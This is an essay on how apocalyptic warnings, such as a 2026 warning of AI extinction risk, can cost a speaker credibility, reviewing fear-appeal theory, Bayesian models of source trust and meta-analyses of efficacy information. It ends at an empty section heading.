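# Perceived Alarmism and the Credibility Costs of Apocalyptic Warnings

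## Why a grave warning might cost its speaker trust

Perceived alarmism is an audience's judgement that a speaker overstates a danger, whether or not the speaker does. Audiences often make this judgement about apocalyptic framing, which presents a hazard mainly through its most catastrophic outcome, such as collapse or extinction. A credibility cost is a loss of trust in a speaker caused by the way he gave a warning. Psychologists and communication researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could produce this loss. The mechanisms differ in which listeners would lose trust and in what a speaker could do to prevent it.

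In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British engineer, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on social media that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*. He was warning of AI extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. One reply was that this is alarmist. In the summary given by Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing AI sceptic, found this "too alarmist as to time horizons" but not implausible.

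The word "alarmism" covers four different complaints, all of which critics have made about AI warnings. Some thought the claim false. TechCentral.ie's columnist allowed that people might do terrible things with AI, but argued that a language model has no mind and so could never decide to wipe out humanity. Others disputed the odds and the date. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, granted that AI carries many real risks but told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. According to Talking Points Memo, a number of mostly left-leaning critics objected to the tone: "They're just trying to scare us." Others suspected the motive. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that such arguments tempt the leading laboratories because they help with recruitment.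 Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the idea as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

Some of these complaints damage a speaker's credibility more than others. TechCentral.ie's columnist rejected Coxon's conclusion but still gave him the benefit of the doubt, reasoning that extreme worries are no sign of being wrong. Marcus went further and defended him against people who were spreading falsehoods about his career and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in all, so Marcus thought he could report what colleagues there think, but that some of his other claims lay outside his expertise. A critic can believe that Coxon is honest and knows his workplace but that his forecast is wrong. It is much harder to trust someone who seems to be trying to frighten people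 for gain. So counting the people who call a warning "alarmist" gives little idea of how much trust the speaker has lost.

### Trust and the other things a warning can change

Source credibility is how competent, honest and well-meaning an audience takes a speaker to be. These three parts date back at least to Aristotle, who held that a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will, according to Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. In the 1950s, the Yale Group of persuasion researchers used only expertness and trustworthiness. James McCroskey and Jason Teven restored good will in 1999. Their questionnaire, reproduced in *Source Credibility Measures*, measures each part with six pairs of opposed adjectives, such as "phony" and "genuine".

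Hendriks and colleagues built a similar scale for experts whom people meet online and know almost nothing about. In their first study, 237 people read a blog post by a fictitious scientist about a fictitious drug to sharpen the mind, then rated the scientist on pairs such as qualified and unqualified, or honest and dishonest. The ratings grouped into expertise, integrity and benevolence. Integrity and benevolence were fairly closely correlated (0.63), and expertise and benevolence much less so (0.37). Readers could evidently think a scientist knew his subject and still doubt his intentions.

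Scientists may be more vulnerable to the charge that they are manipulating people than to the charge that they have the facts wrong. *‘Follow the science’* summarises earlier research, which found that people generally rate scientists' competence above their benevolence and integrity. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* reports moderately high trust overall, 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a higher rating for competence, 4.02.

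A warning can affect trust in the speaker, belief in the danger, emotion (mostly fear) and action, and these need not change together. A pregnant woman in rural Namibia told a focus group that she would rather her baby died than take the medicine that prevents HIV from passing to the child at birth. Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, explain that she lived in constant fear of AIDS but was also afraid that taking the drugs and feeding her baby formula would make them both outcasts. She believed in the danger and feared it but refused to act, and nothing in the story suggests that she thought the health workers were lying to her. Marcus, by contrast, has a fair amount of trust in Coxon but little belief in the forecast.

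Researchers have mostly studied warnings in the form of the fear appeal, a message that stresses a danger to make people adopt a recommended response, such as "Smoking will kill you, so call this number." Coxon's sentence, taken alone, is hardly a fear appeal, because it recommends nothing to the reader. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest pooled analysis of these experiments, covers 248 samples and examines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear itself. The analysis does not include trust in the speaker as an outcome, so even a very favourable average would not show how a frightening message affects the speaker's reputation.

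### Fear without a remedy

The best-known theory of why frightening messages fail is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte built from earlier work by Irving Janis, Howard Leventhal and Ronald Rogers in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* still describes it as the predominant framework in health communication. Earlier theorists had looked only at the people who did what a message recommended and had classed everyone else as not responding. Witte thought that some of those others had felt no fear, while the rest had felt a good deal and had spent their effort on getting rid of it.

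On her account, a listener makes two appraisals in turn. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, illustrates them with a notice that urges students to wear ice cleats because falls on icy pavements kill and injure people every year. The reader first appraises the threat by asking how bad such a fall would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). A student in Florida may agree that the falls are dreadful but feel quite safe, so she has no reason to read on and the notice has no effect on her. A student in Alaska sees that it concerns her and goes on to appraise efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended response would reduce the danger, in this case that cleats prevent falls. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the response, in this case that she can find and afford a pair.

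If she believes both, she turns to the danger and probably buys the cleats, a response Witte called danger control. If either belief is missing, she takes the threat seriously but sees no way to deal with it. Being afraid is unpleasant, so she tries to reduce the fear instead, which Witte called fear control. Ferrara and colleagues list three ways of doing so, with breast cancer screening as their example. A woman may ignore the information, refuse to believe that the threat is real, or reject the message as an attempt to manipulate her. Defensive rejection is the general term for easing one's fear by denying the danger, avoiding the message or disparaging its source.

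Many apocalyptic warnings describe a threat that would kill everyone, so severity and susceptibility are as high as they can be, but efficacy is weak. Suppose a speaker warns of extinction by AI and asks his listeners to write to their representatives. Anyone can write a letter, so self-efficacy is no problem, but response efficacy very likely is, because few people think one letter will change what a handful of companies and governments do. On Witte's account, people need both beliefs to respond to the danger itself, so a listener who accepts the warning should end up managing her fear instead.

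How that affects her trust in the speaker depends on how she manages it. If she simply avoids the subject, her trust may not suffer. If she denies the danger, she has to explain to herself why he asserted it, and "he exaggerates" is an easy explanation. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, measured denial in almost those words, asking people whether information about heart disease, cancer and similar illnesses "has been exaggerated". If she concludes that he is manipulating her, her trust in him suffers directly. Under this theory, we should therefore expect the speaker to lose credibility among people who found the threat real and the remedy useless. People who never believed in the threat should shrug, like the student in Florida. A speaker who adds a remedy that his listeners think would work should lose less credibility.

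Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish strong and weak versions of the efficacy claim, which are easy to confuse. In the strong version, a fear appeal without efficacy information has the opposite of its intended effect, while in the weak version it only works less well or does nothing. People who say that doom-laden messages are "counterproductive" need the strong version, but the pooled experiments favour the weak one. Neither version can establish a loss of trust, because both concern attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

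Moussaoui and colleagues also found a result that does not fit Witte's account well. They gave 230 people, most of them in Mexico, one of three versions of a Red Cross course on healthy living: videos about the threat alone, the threat followed by advice on coping with it, or the advice followed by the threat. On Witte's account, the advice should have raised efficacy, people's sense that they can protect themselves, and reduced defensiveness. The three versions produced no significant differences, and participants with higher efficacy scored higher on denial, although Witte's account predicts lower scores. The evidence is weak, because the measure of denial had only two questions, which did not agree well with each other, and the link between efficacy and denial is a correlation among people who had all seen the frightening material. It is still a reason not to assume that ending a warning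 with advice will stop an audience from calling the rest exaggerated.

### Pressure, fairness and motive

Ferrara and colleagues treat reactance as one of the ways to control fear, but psychologists also study it apart from fear. Jack Brehm, who introduced the idea in the 1960s, held that people who feel someone restricting their freedom want it back, and may recover it by doing or believing the opposite of what that person urges. A parent who nags a teenager to wear a coat can arouse reactance without causing any fear.

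On this account, how much trust a speaker loses should depend more on how hard the warning presses its listeners than on the size of the catastrophe. A speaker who calmly describes a small chance of extinction and asks for nothing should lose little trust, while one who says that decent people have no choice but to support a ban should lose more. In practice, pressure and the size of the catastrophe tend to go together, because almost any demand can seem justified if everyone's life is at stake. Listeners whose work or pleasures the demand would restrict should be the most irritated. People who show reactance may still do what the speaker wants, however. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a four-country study of cigarette warning labels in which people who showed more reactance were slightly more likely to try to stop smoking. Perhaps the labels that annoyed smokers were also the hardest to forget.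 A speaker might therefore get people to act and still be disliked for it, and a study that recorded only behaviour would miss the dislike.

A different source of resistance is the belief in a just world. Melvin Lerner, the social psychologist who developed the concept, thought that people need to see the world as orderly, with people generally getting what they deserve, because otherwise it would make little sense to work, save or behave well. A catastrophe that kills everybody contradicts that belief because small children die along with the people who caused it, and good conduct protects no one. A listener attached to the belief can hold it less firmly or decide that the catastrophe won't happen, and the second is less painful.

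If this explanation is right, dire warnings should lose the most ground with people who believe strongly in a just world, and should do worst when they dwell on innocent victims or offer no way out. A message that ends with a workable solution should threaten that belief much less. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested the idea with messages about climate change. But the idea mainly explains why people disbelieve the danger. The speaker loses trust only if a listener who has decided the catastrophe won't happen also blames him for predicting it. She could just as easily conclude that he is sincere but mistaken, as TechCentral.ie's columnist was willing to think of Coxon.

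Suspicion about motives directly reduces trust in the speaker. Hendriks and colleagues point out that anyone who defers to experts risks being misled, by accident or because the expert has something to gain, and that sensible listeners stay alert to this even while they rely on experts for most of what they know. When researchers have asked laypeople how they decide whether to trust a scientist, they have mentioned expertise and any interest that conflicts with the public's. A warning invites such suspicion because the speaker obviously wants something from listeners. He may also want donations, votes, readers or a reputation for foresight, and a frightening message visibly helps with all of these.

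A warning is poor evidence if the speaker would have given it whether or not it was true because he benefits from giving it. The same warning should therefore reduce trust in some speakers more than in others. An executive who says that his own company's product might end the world may be suspected, as Gulf News reports, of trying to make the company's work sound important. An engineer who says it while resigning should lose less trust, since he has given up the job that the warning would make sound important. The accusation that Coxon was a party operative suggests that resigning offers limited protection, because some hostile listeners who could not point to a commercial motive alleged a political one. The damage should show up in ratings of integrity and benevolence but might not affect ratings of expertise, because listeners can distrust a speaker's motives without doubting that he knows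 his product.

### Updating about the speaker

The mechanisms so far all involve some discomfort or suspicion, but a listener who feels neither can also lose trust by reasoning about what sort of person would give such a warning.

Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a speaker is careful and a 20% chance that he exaggerates. She thinks an exaggerator would give a grave warning of this kind 60% of the time, but a careful speaker only 10% of the time, because she finds the danger far-fetched. Before she hears the warning, the chance that the speaker is careful and will give it is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, and the chance that he exaggerates and will give it is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. Once she hears it, the chance that he is careful is 8 out of 20, or 40%, so her trust has halved.

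Another listener hears the same warning but finds the danger quite plausible, and thinks a careful speaker would give it 50% of the time. The chance that the speaker is careful and gives the warning is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, while the chance that the speaker is an exaggerator and gives it is still 12%. After hearing the warning, she puts the chance that the speaker is careful at 40/52, or about 77%, slightly below the 80% she started with.

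Both listeners applied Bayes' rule, and neither was biased or upset. The change in trust depends on the ratio between the two rates. Trust falls when exaggerators seem likelier than careful people to give the warning, and rises when they seem less likely to. The same words lower trust more with a sceptical audience, and would raise it somewhat with a sufficiently convinced one.

Extending the example shows what happens to belief in the danger. Suppose that careful speakers warn if and only if the danger is real, so the listener expects them to warn at a rate equal to the probability she initially gives the danger. Suppose also that exaggerators warn 60% of the time, whether or not the danger is real.

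| Listener's initial belief in the danger | Trust in the speaker after the warning (80% before) | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 46% |
| 50% | 77% | 88% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 86% | 99% |

The numbers are invented and the assumption that careful speakers never err is generous, so the last column is not a forecast. Still, in the top row, the sceptic's trust in the speaker fell by half while her belief in the danger more than quadrupled. A single warning can make a listener more concerned about the danger and, at the same time, make her trust the speaker less.

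The loss of trust affects how the listener receives the speaker's next claim. Suppose that claim is about something unrelated, that she thinks it equally likely to be true or false, and that exaggerators again make such claims 60% of the time whether or not they are true. His word would have raised her belief to 88% when her trust was 80%, but raises it only to 68% now that her trust is 40%. Her experience of other speakers also matters. If she remembers several false alarms, that is, warnings not followed by the event they warned of, she has reason to think that exaggerators give warnings more often than she had supposed. If the sceptic raises her estimate of their rate from 60% to 90%, the warning lowers her trust to 31% instead of 40%.

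Philosophers modeled how a claim affects trust in its source before psychologists tested such models. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) compare two of these models in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one is no better than a coin flip, so a listener's trust falls after any claim she considered less than 50% likely. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model also allows for a source whose word counts as evidence for the opposite, such as a used-car dealer who praises one vehicle over another. Under this model a warning can backfire, because a listener who sees a campaigner as this kind of source will believe in the danger less after hearing him.

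Collins and colleagues then tested whether people behave this way. In one experiment, 131 people rated a speaker's reliability, read a claim by him and rated him again. The claims were about everyday matters. Michael, described to some participants as a nurse and to others as a drug addict, recommended either plenty of liquids or valium for a severe cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings fell by 1.12 points after unexpected claims and rose by 0.45 after expected ones. When the team repeated the experiment online with 79 people, the rise appeared again, but the fall was only 0.2 points and not distinguishable from zero. People in a companion sample, recruited the same way, had rated the unexpected claims as less implausible than people in the original study did (4.31 on the scale, against 2.96), so a Bayesian listener would have had less reason to mark the speaker down. That may account for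 the difference, or the original fall may have been partly due to chance.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the loss of trust lasts, because it never mentioned reliability. The 416 participants judged a speaker's claim, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Some had first read that the speaker had made an expected remark on an unrelated subject to someone else, some had read an unexpected one, and a third group had read no earlier remark. The unexpected remarks sounded unlikely but had not been shown to be wrong. People who read them rated the later claim 0.64 points lower than people who read the expected remarks. They also rated it 0.56 points lower than the group with no earlier remark, but that difference did not pass the team's own test for a definite effect.

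The experiments did not involve catastrophe, fear or a divisive subject, so they support the reasoning but do not show how much trust someone warning of extinction should expect to lose. A listener who follows this reasoning will lose as much trust in a speaker who is right about an unlikely danger as in one who is wrong, until events or further evidence separate them. And people with inside knowledge are especially likely to say things that surprise outsiders. A speaker's title should protect him to some extent, since it raises the starting figure of 80%. But listeners know that people can claim titles they do not deserve, and *Whom to trust?* describes checking a speaker's message against one's own knowledge as the most straightforward way to judge him.

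### What a proper test needs

Testing whether apocalyptic framing reduces trust in a speaker requires a milder version of the same message, with the same speaker, evidence, length and recommended response. Only the prominence of the worst outcome should change. In Coxon's case, both versions might describe him in the same words and report the same incidents at the same companies, with one dwelling on extinction and the other on accidents and loss of control. Comparing the warning with no message at all would not isolate the effect of the framing, because the speaker might lose trust merely by raising an unwelcome subject. The milder version also has to be something an honest person could say. If it makes a different factual claim, any difference in trust may arise because the audience thinks one of the claims is false.

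To test whether a grave warning makes people trust its speaker less, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of the warning. People choose whom they read and listen to, and those who call a campaigner alarmist often distrusted him before he gave the warning. A survey will find that they trust him less, but it can't show whether his warning contributed.

The third requirement, and the one researchers most often leave out, is a measure of trust in the speaker taken after the message. The studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled all manipulated the level of fear and had a comparison group, so many of them could have answered the question with a few more questionnaire items. Those items would have to ask about the speaker rather than whether the information was exaggerated, since a listener can think it was and blame the headline writer. The scale by Hendriks and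 colleagues, which measures expertise, integrity and benevolence, would be suitable. In a separate experiment with 137 people, they varied what readers learned about an expert, and scores on all three parts changed. The separate scores would also help to identify the complaint, because a fall in expertise suggests that listeners thought the speaker was mistaken, while a fall in integrity or benevolence suggests that they thought he was manipulative.

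Further measurements would help distinguish the mechanisms. If people lose trust because they are frightened and have no remedy, the loss should be concentrated among listeners who took the danger seriously, and it should shrink when the message offers a response they believe in. If listeners are updating in a Bayesian manner, the loss should be concentrated among those who doubted the danger from the start, and a remedy should make little difference. Asking people what they think of the danger before they read the warning would help decide between these two accounts. Researchers could also vary how much the speaker demands of the audience to detect reactance, and what the speaker stands to gain to detect suspicion of motives.

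Collins and colleagues' method of testing whether people believe an unrelated second claim is also worth copying. It avoids asking people outright whether they trust the speaker, which may plant the doubt the question is meant to detect, and it measures whether they believe him next time. The study also suggests that such experiments need large samples. With 416 participants in three groups and an estimated effect of about a third of a standard deviation, the comparison with the baseline group was inconclusive. An experiment of the usual size, with about fifty people per group, could easily miss a loss of trust that large.

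## Pooled experiments on fear appeals and efficacy information

Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s, often with contradictory results. Several teams have therefore pooled the experiments in meta-analyses, which average many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. These meta-analyses are the best evidence on whether frightening messages persuade people and whether they backfire when they offer no remedy.

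### The average effect

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles, 9% of them unpublished, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a message designed to frighten them with people who received no message, a neutral one or a less frightening one. In 170 of the samples, researchers measured only one outcome (attitudes, intentions or behaviour). Where they measured more than one, Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged them into a single figure.

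The average effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to the recommended view or action than about 61% of the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

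In the 71 samples with a measure of fear, the messages had an effect on fear of 1.00, more than three times their effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Road safety research shows a similar gap. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled 13 experiments and found a strong effect on fear, with a correlation of 0.64. But in the 27 samples on safe driving that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero.

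Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. When they grouped the samples by the content of the message, the behaviour it recommended and the people who received it, no group had an average effect reliably below zero. Some fear appeals may still backfire, because the results differed between studies far more than chance would produce. The team estimated that about 85% of the variation between studies reflected real differences. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effects have a standard deviation of around 0.45. If they follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are below zero. Some of these negative effects may come from flawed experiments, but others may be real cases of backfire that share no feature the team examined.

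### Messages without a remedy

Tannenbaum and colleagues divided their samples by whether the frightening message included a statement that the recommended response works or that the reader can carry it out. The average effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples with such a statement and 0.21 in the 154 without one. The confidence interval for messages without a statement ran from 0.13 to 0.29, so they still persuaded people on average. These results contradict the strong version of the efficacy claim, which predicts that such messages backfire, and support the weak version, which predicts only that they persuade less.

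Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, gave the strong version of the backfire claim a better test by separating messages that were silent about efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it. One HIV experiment, for example, told some readers that they could become infected even while using a condom. Messages that frighten people and then call the remedy unreliable should be the most likely to backfire, but the 17 comparisons involving such messages had an average effect of 0.23, still in the intended direction. Messages that called the remedy hard to carry out had an average effect of 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero. Messages that were discouraging on both counts had an average effect of 0.17 across eight comparisons with a total of 543 people. There were few comparisons with discouraging messages, partly because researchers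 consider it unethical to lower people's confidence in a remedy, so a modest backfire could have gone unnoticed.

Messages with no efficacy statement probably still work because listeners supply the remedy themselves. Bigsby and Albarracín cite Kim Witte and Mike Allen's view that people who receive no efficacy information rely on past experience and prior beliefs. A smoker who reads that cigarettes kill already knows that the remedy is to quit, and probably knows people who have quit. For most of the threats in these experiments, then, leaving out the efficacy statement is quite different from having no remedy. Someone who hears for the first time that AI may cause human extinction has no such experience, so the average of 0.21 may overstate the effect on her.

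The meta-analysis that comes closest to her situation is much smaller. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, in all four combinations of high and low. Six studies qualified. A more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (0.71). They advised health campaigners to use threats only when pilot studies have shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

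Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the analysis by Peters and colleagues as finding negative effects, which seems to overstate its results. Bigsby and Albarracín list its overall effect on behaviour as 0.11, which was not significant, and Peters and colleagues report that threat had no effect without efficacy, which is the most pessimistic version of the weak hypothesis. The large and small meta-analyses therefore differ on whether a warning without a remedy does a little good or none, and neither supports the claim that it reliably does harm.

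### Response efficacy and self-efficacy

Bigsby and Albarracín tested whether a message needs to address both response efficacy and self-efficacy, as Witte's theory and most others imply. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The overall effect was 0.31.

That figure is very close to the 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because Bigsby and Albarracín started from the same list of studies and added only 15 new comparisons. They report that only 23% of the variation between their studies was real, against 85% in the earlier analysis. That is an odd gap for two such similar collections. The 23% comes from a model that already allows for differences between studies, which may have made the remaining variation look small.

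Messages with positive response-efficacy information, such as a statement that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus, had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages without any. Positive self-efficacy information, such as a statement that getting the vaccine is easy, made no visible difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without it). Bigsby and Albarracín recommend always including positive response-efficacy information in a fear appeal.

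The result on self-efficacy is less secure than the result on response efficacy. It rests mainly on comparing studies with different topics, audiences and messages, and two-thirds of the comparisons included no self-efficacy information. Only one of the 84 papers, by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux in 1987, varied the two kinds of information independently. To address this, Bigsby and Albarracín examined the 19 comparisons in which experimenters had varied efficacy information within a frightening message. Adding it raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79, and the increase was similar whether experimenters had varied response efficacy alone (0.73) or both kinds together (0.81). But the estimate for response efficacy alone is very imprecise because it comes from only six comparisons, with 340 people.

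Those within-study effects are much larger than the difference of 0.17 between studies, and they agree well with the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found. They are probably larger partly because some of the comparison messages disparaged the remedy. Still, when researchers deliberately vary efficacy information, it has a large effect, larger than the comparison between messages that don't mention efficacy and reassuring ones would suggest.

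Older meta-analyses found a larger role for self-efficacy. According to figures reproduced by Bigsby and Albarracín, Witte and Allen found in 2000 that fear appeals with self-efficacy statements had effects between 0.23 and 0.35, depending on the outcome, and those with response-efficacy statements between 0.26 and 0.34. In 2014, Paschal Sheeran and colleagues pooled studies of messages about risk, including messages that were not fear appeals. The effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.38 when a message raised only people's sense that the response works, and 0.98 when it also raised their sense that they could manage it.

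The apparent conflict with Sheeran may arise because Bigsby and Albarracín asked whether the text of a message contained encouragement, while Sheeran and colleagues asked whether people felt more capable afterwards. A message can include a sentence such as "It'll be easy, don't worry" without making anyone feel more capable. Bigsby and Albarracín themselves suggest that the self-efficacy messages may have been weaker than the others, or that many people were already confident enough.

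### Why the teams disagree

The teams' rules account for much of the disagreement. They counted different outcomes and had different ways of deciding whether efficacy was high.

| Team | Outcomes | What counted as efficacy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen (2000) | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | A statement in the message | Effects of 0.23 to 0.35 with efficacy statements |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour | A variation that experimenters made independently of threat | Threat: 0.31 with high efficacy, no effect with low |
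| Sheeran and colleagues (2014) | Intentions, behaviour | A change in what people believed | 0.38 if response efficacy rose, 0.98 if both kinds rose |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | Any efficacy statement in the message | 0.43 with a statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions, behaviour | Each kind of statement, coded separately | Response efficacy: 0.35 with, 0.18 without. Self-efficacy: 0.29 with, 0.31 without |

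Strict inclusion rules give better evidence about causes but leave very few studies. The six experiments that Peters and colleagues kept randomly assigned who received efficacy information, so the information itself probably caused the difference. Six studies are too few to show whether the result holds across topics and audiences. Tannenbaum and colleagues had many studies, but efficacy statements were not randomly assigned to them. Researchers who include efficacy statements may also write better messages or choose easier behaviours, and the team acknowledges that such comparisons are correlational.

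The choice of outcome matters because people often intend things they never do. Tannenbaum and colleagues say they averaged the three outcomes because these moved together in the 17 samples that included all three, and that separate analyses gave consistent results. However, much of their evidence on behaviour is self-reported. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions towards vaccination, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many were vaccinated.

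In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) reviewed the experiments and concluded that they do not support positive effects of fear appeals. They argued that confronting people with the consequences of their behaviour changes it only in rare circumstances, because people who doubt they can cope with a threat react defensively. They also blamed health psychologists for continuing to promote the technique.

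Moussaoui and colleagues list seven published commentaries on the article. In one, *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018), White and Albarracín insist that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. John Malouff took a middle position in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018). He agreed that behaviour is the most important outcome and that experiments are a good way to study it. On his reading, the case against fear appeals depended on the claims that no convincing experiment shows they work on people with low self-efficacy and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Malouff disputed that smokers' self-efficacy is so low, and thought that Kok's team had neglected efforts to stop people from starting to smoke. Peters, Ruiter and colleagues replied for the original team in *Towards consensus on fear appeals*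 (2018).

Two groups of researchers produced much of this literature. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok worked on both the small meta-analysis and the 2018 critique. Dolores Albarracín, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on both of the large meta-analyses and on one of the replies to Kok. The groups agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that frightening messages work better when people have reason to believe in the remedy. They disagree about how much to trust studies of intentions and how often real audiences already believe in the remedy.

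### More frightening messages and mentions of death

A speaker who gives an apocalyptic warning could usually have given a merely grave one, so comparing two frightening messages is more useful to him than comparing a frightening message with none. Twenty-one of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues allowed this comparison because the experimenters had used at least three levels of fear. The average difference in effect between the most frightening message and the middle one was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The team suggests that fear appeals reach a maximum effect, beyond which more fear neither helps nor harms. Individual results ranged from 1.06 in favour of the more frightening message to 2.58 in favour of the milder one, the latter in a 1965 study of people who had already been vaccinated. If the average holds for warnings of extinction, a speaker who goes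 from grave to apocalyptic gains no extra persuasion to offset any trust he loses.

Bigsby and Albarracín describe recent studies that tracked changes in each person's fear instead of comparing separate groups. Those studies found a curved relation between fear and persuasion, while group comparisons had found a straight one. A person may therefore become harder to persuade as her fear keeps rising, even if a group that saw a scarier message is no harder to persuade than a group that saw a milder one.

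Apocalyptic framing mainly raises severity, which is not very effective by itself. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, messages that raised only severity had an effect of 0.23, while messages that raised both severity and susceptibility, the reader's own risk, had an effect of 0.39. For behaviour, raising both had a reliable effect (interval 0.24 to 0.63), but raising severity alone did not (interval −0.08 to 0.42). An extinction warning does apply to everyone, but a listener who thinks extinction extremely unlikely in effect learns nothing new from it, because she already knew extinction would be very bad.

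Extinction warnings are also about death. According to terror management theory, reminding people that they will die makes them anxious. They first reduce this anxiety by refuting the information or putting it out of mind, and later protect themselves by bolstering their self-esteem and pursuing long-term goals. A fear appeal that mentions death should therefore work better after a delay than at first. It should also work better when the recommended behaviour makes people feel good about themselves, like dieting, and worse when they have to give up something that does, like tanning.

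Messages mentioned death in 89 of the 248 samples. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for any of these predictions. They checked whether the confidence intervals of two groups overlapped and, if so, treated the groups as equal. For same-day outcomes, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 (interval 0.04 to 0.27), against 0.34 (0.25 to 0.44) for messages that did not. The intervals overlap only between 0.25 and 0.27.

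Checking for overlap is a strict test, however, because two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap slightly. A direct comparison using the same figures gives a gap of 0.18, give or take 0.15, which most researchers would count as a real difference. After more than two weeks, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.35, roughly in line with the theory. The case for a penalty is still weak, because Tannenbaum and colleagues say that regression analyses agreed with their overlap test, this is one gap among many a reader could pick out, and studies that mention death probably differ in other ways. The group that looks worst for the speaker, messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something good for their self-esteem, averaged −0.11 over 18 samples, which is not reliably different from zero. On this evidence, mentioning death may weaken a message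 somewhat at first but does not make it backfire.

In all these studies, the death was an ordinary one that the reader could avoid or postpone. The team's categories do not distinguish one reader's death from the end of humanity, which the reader could not escape by changing their own behavior.

### Personal and collective remedies

Most of the remedies in this literature are actions individuals take for their own benefit, such as using condoms, quitting smoking, brushing their teeth or getting vaccinated. Of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues, 202 concerned health. The exceptions include a 1975 study of attitudes towards energy use during the energy crisis and a 1985 study of election campaigns.

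A collective remedy works only if many people or a few powerful ones act. A vaccine that halves a woman's risk of a disease does so whether or not her neighbours are vaccinated, but her letter to a politician helps only if many others write too. To think writing worthwhile, she needs what psychologists call collective efficacy, the belief that a group can bring about a result by acting together. That belief depends on what she thinks of other people and of politicians, so a speaker can't instil it by describing the remedy accurately.

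Bigsby and Albarracín found information about response efficacy most useful, while information about self-efficacy, which a campaign for letters or signatures can easily supply, added nothing in their analysis. A speaker might therefore be tempted to exaggerate how much a signature will achieve. That would probably make the message more persuasive, but it would give listeners another reason to think that he overstates things.

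The pooled results contain little evidence on threats that call for collective action. Bigsby and Albarracín had 11 comparisons, with 2,228 people, on the environment or society. The average effect was 0.06, the lowest of their ten topics, compared with 0.10 for dental hygiene and 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had 13 such samples and found a larger effect of 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Part of the difference may be that Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes, which are easier to change than intentions or behaviour when one person's action makes little difference. The samples also differ in other ways, and neither team coded whether the remedy was personal or collective. The small effects for environmental messages are consistent with the idea that doubts about response efficacy weaken them, but neither analysis tested this.

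In Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals that recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, had an effect of 0.43, while those that recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising, had an effect of 0.21. A frightening message might therefore get people to sign a petition, which is a single act, more easily than it gets them to keep up years of political effort.

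### The missing measure of trust

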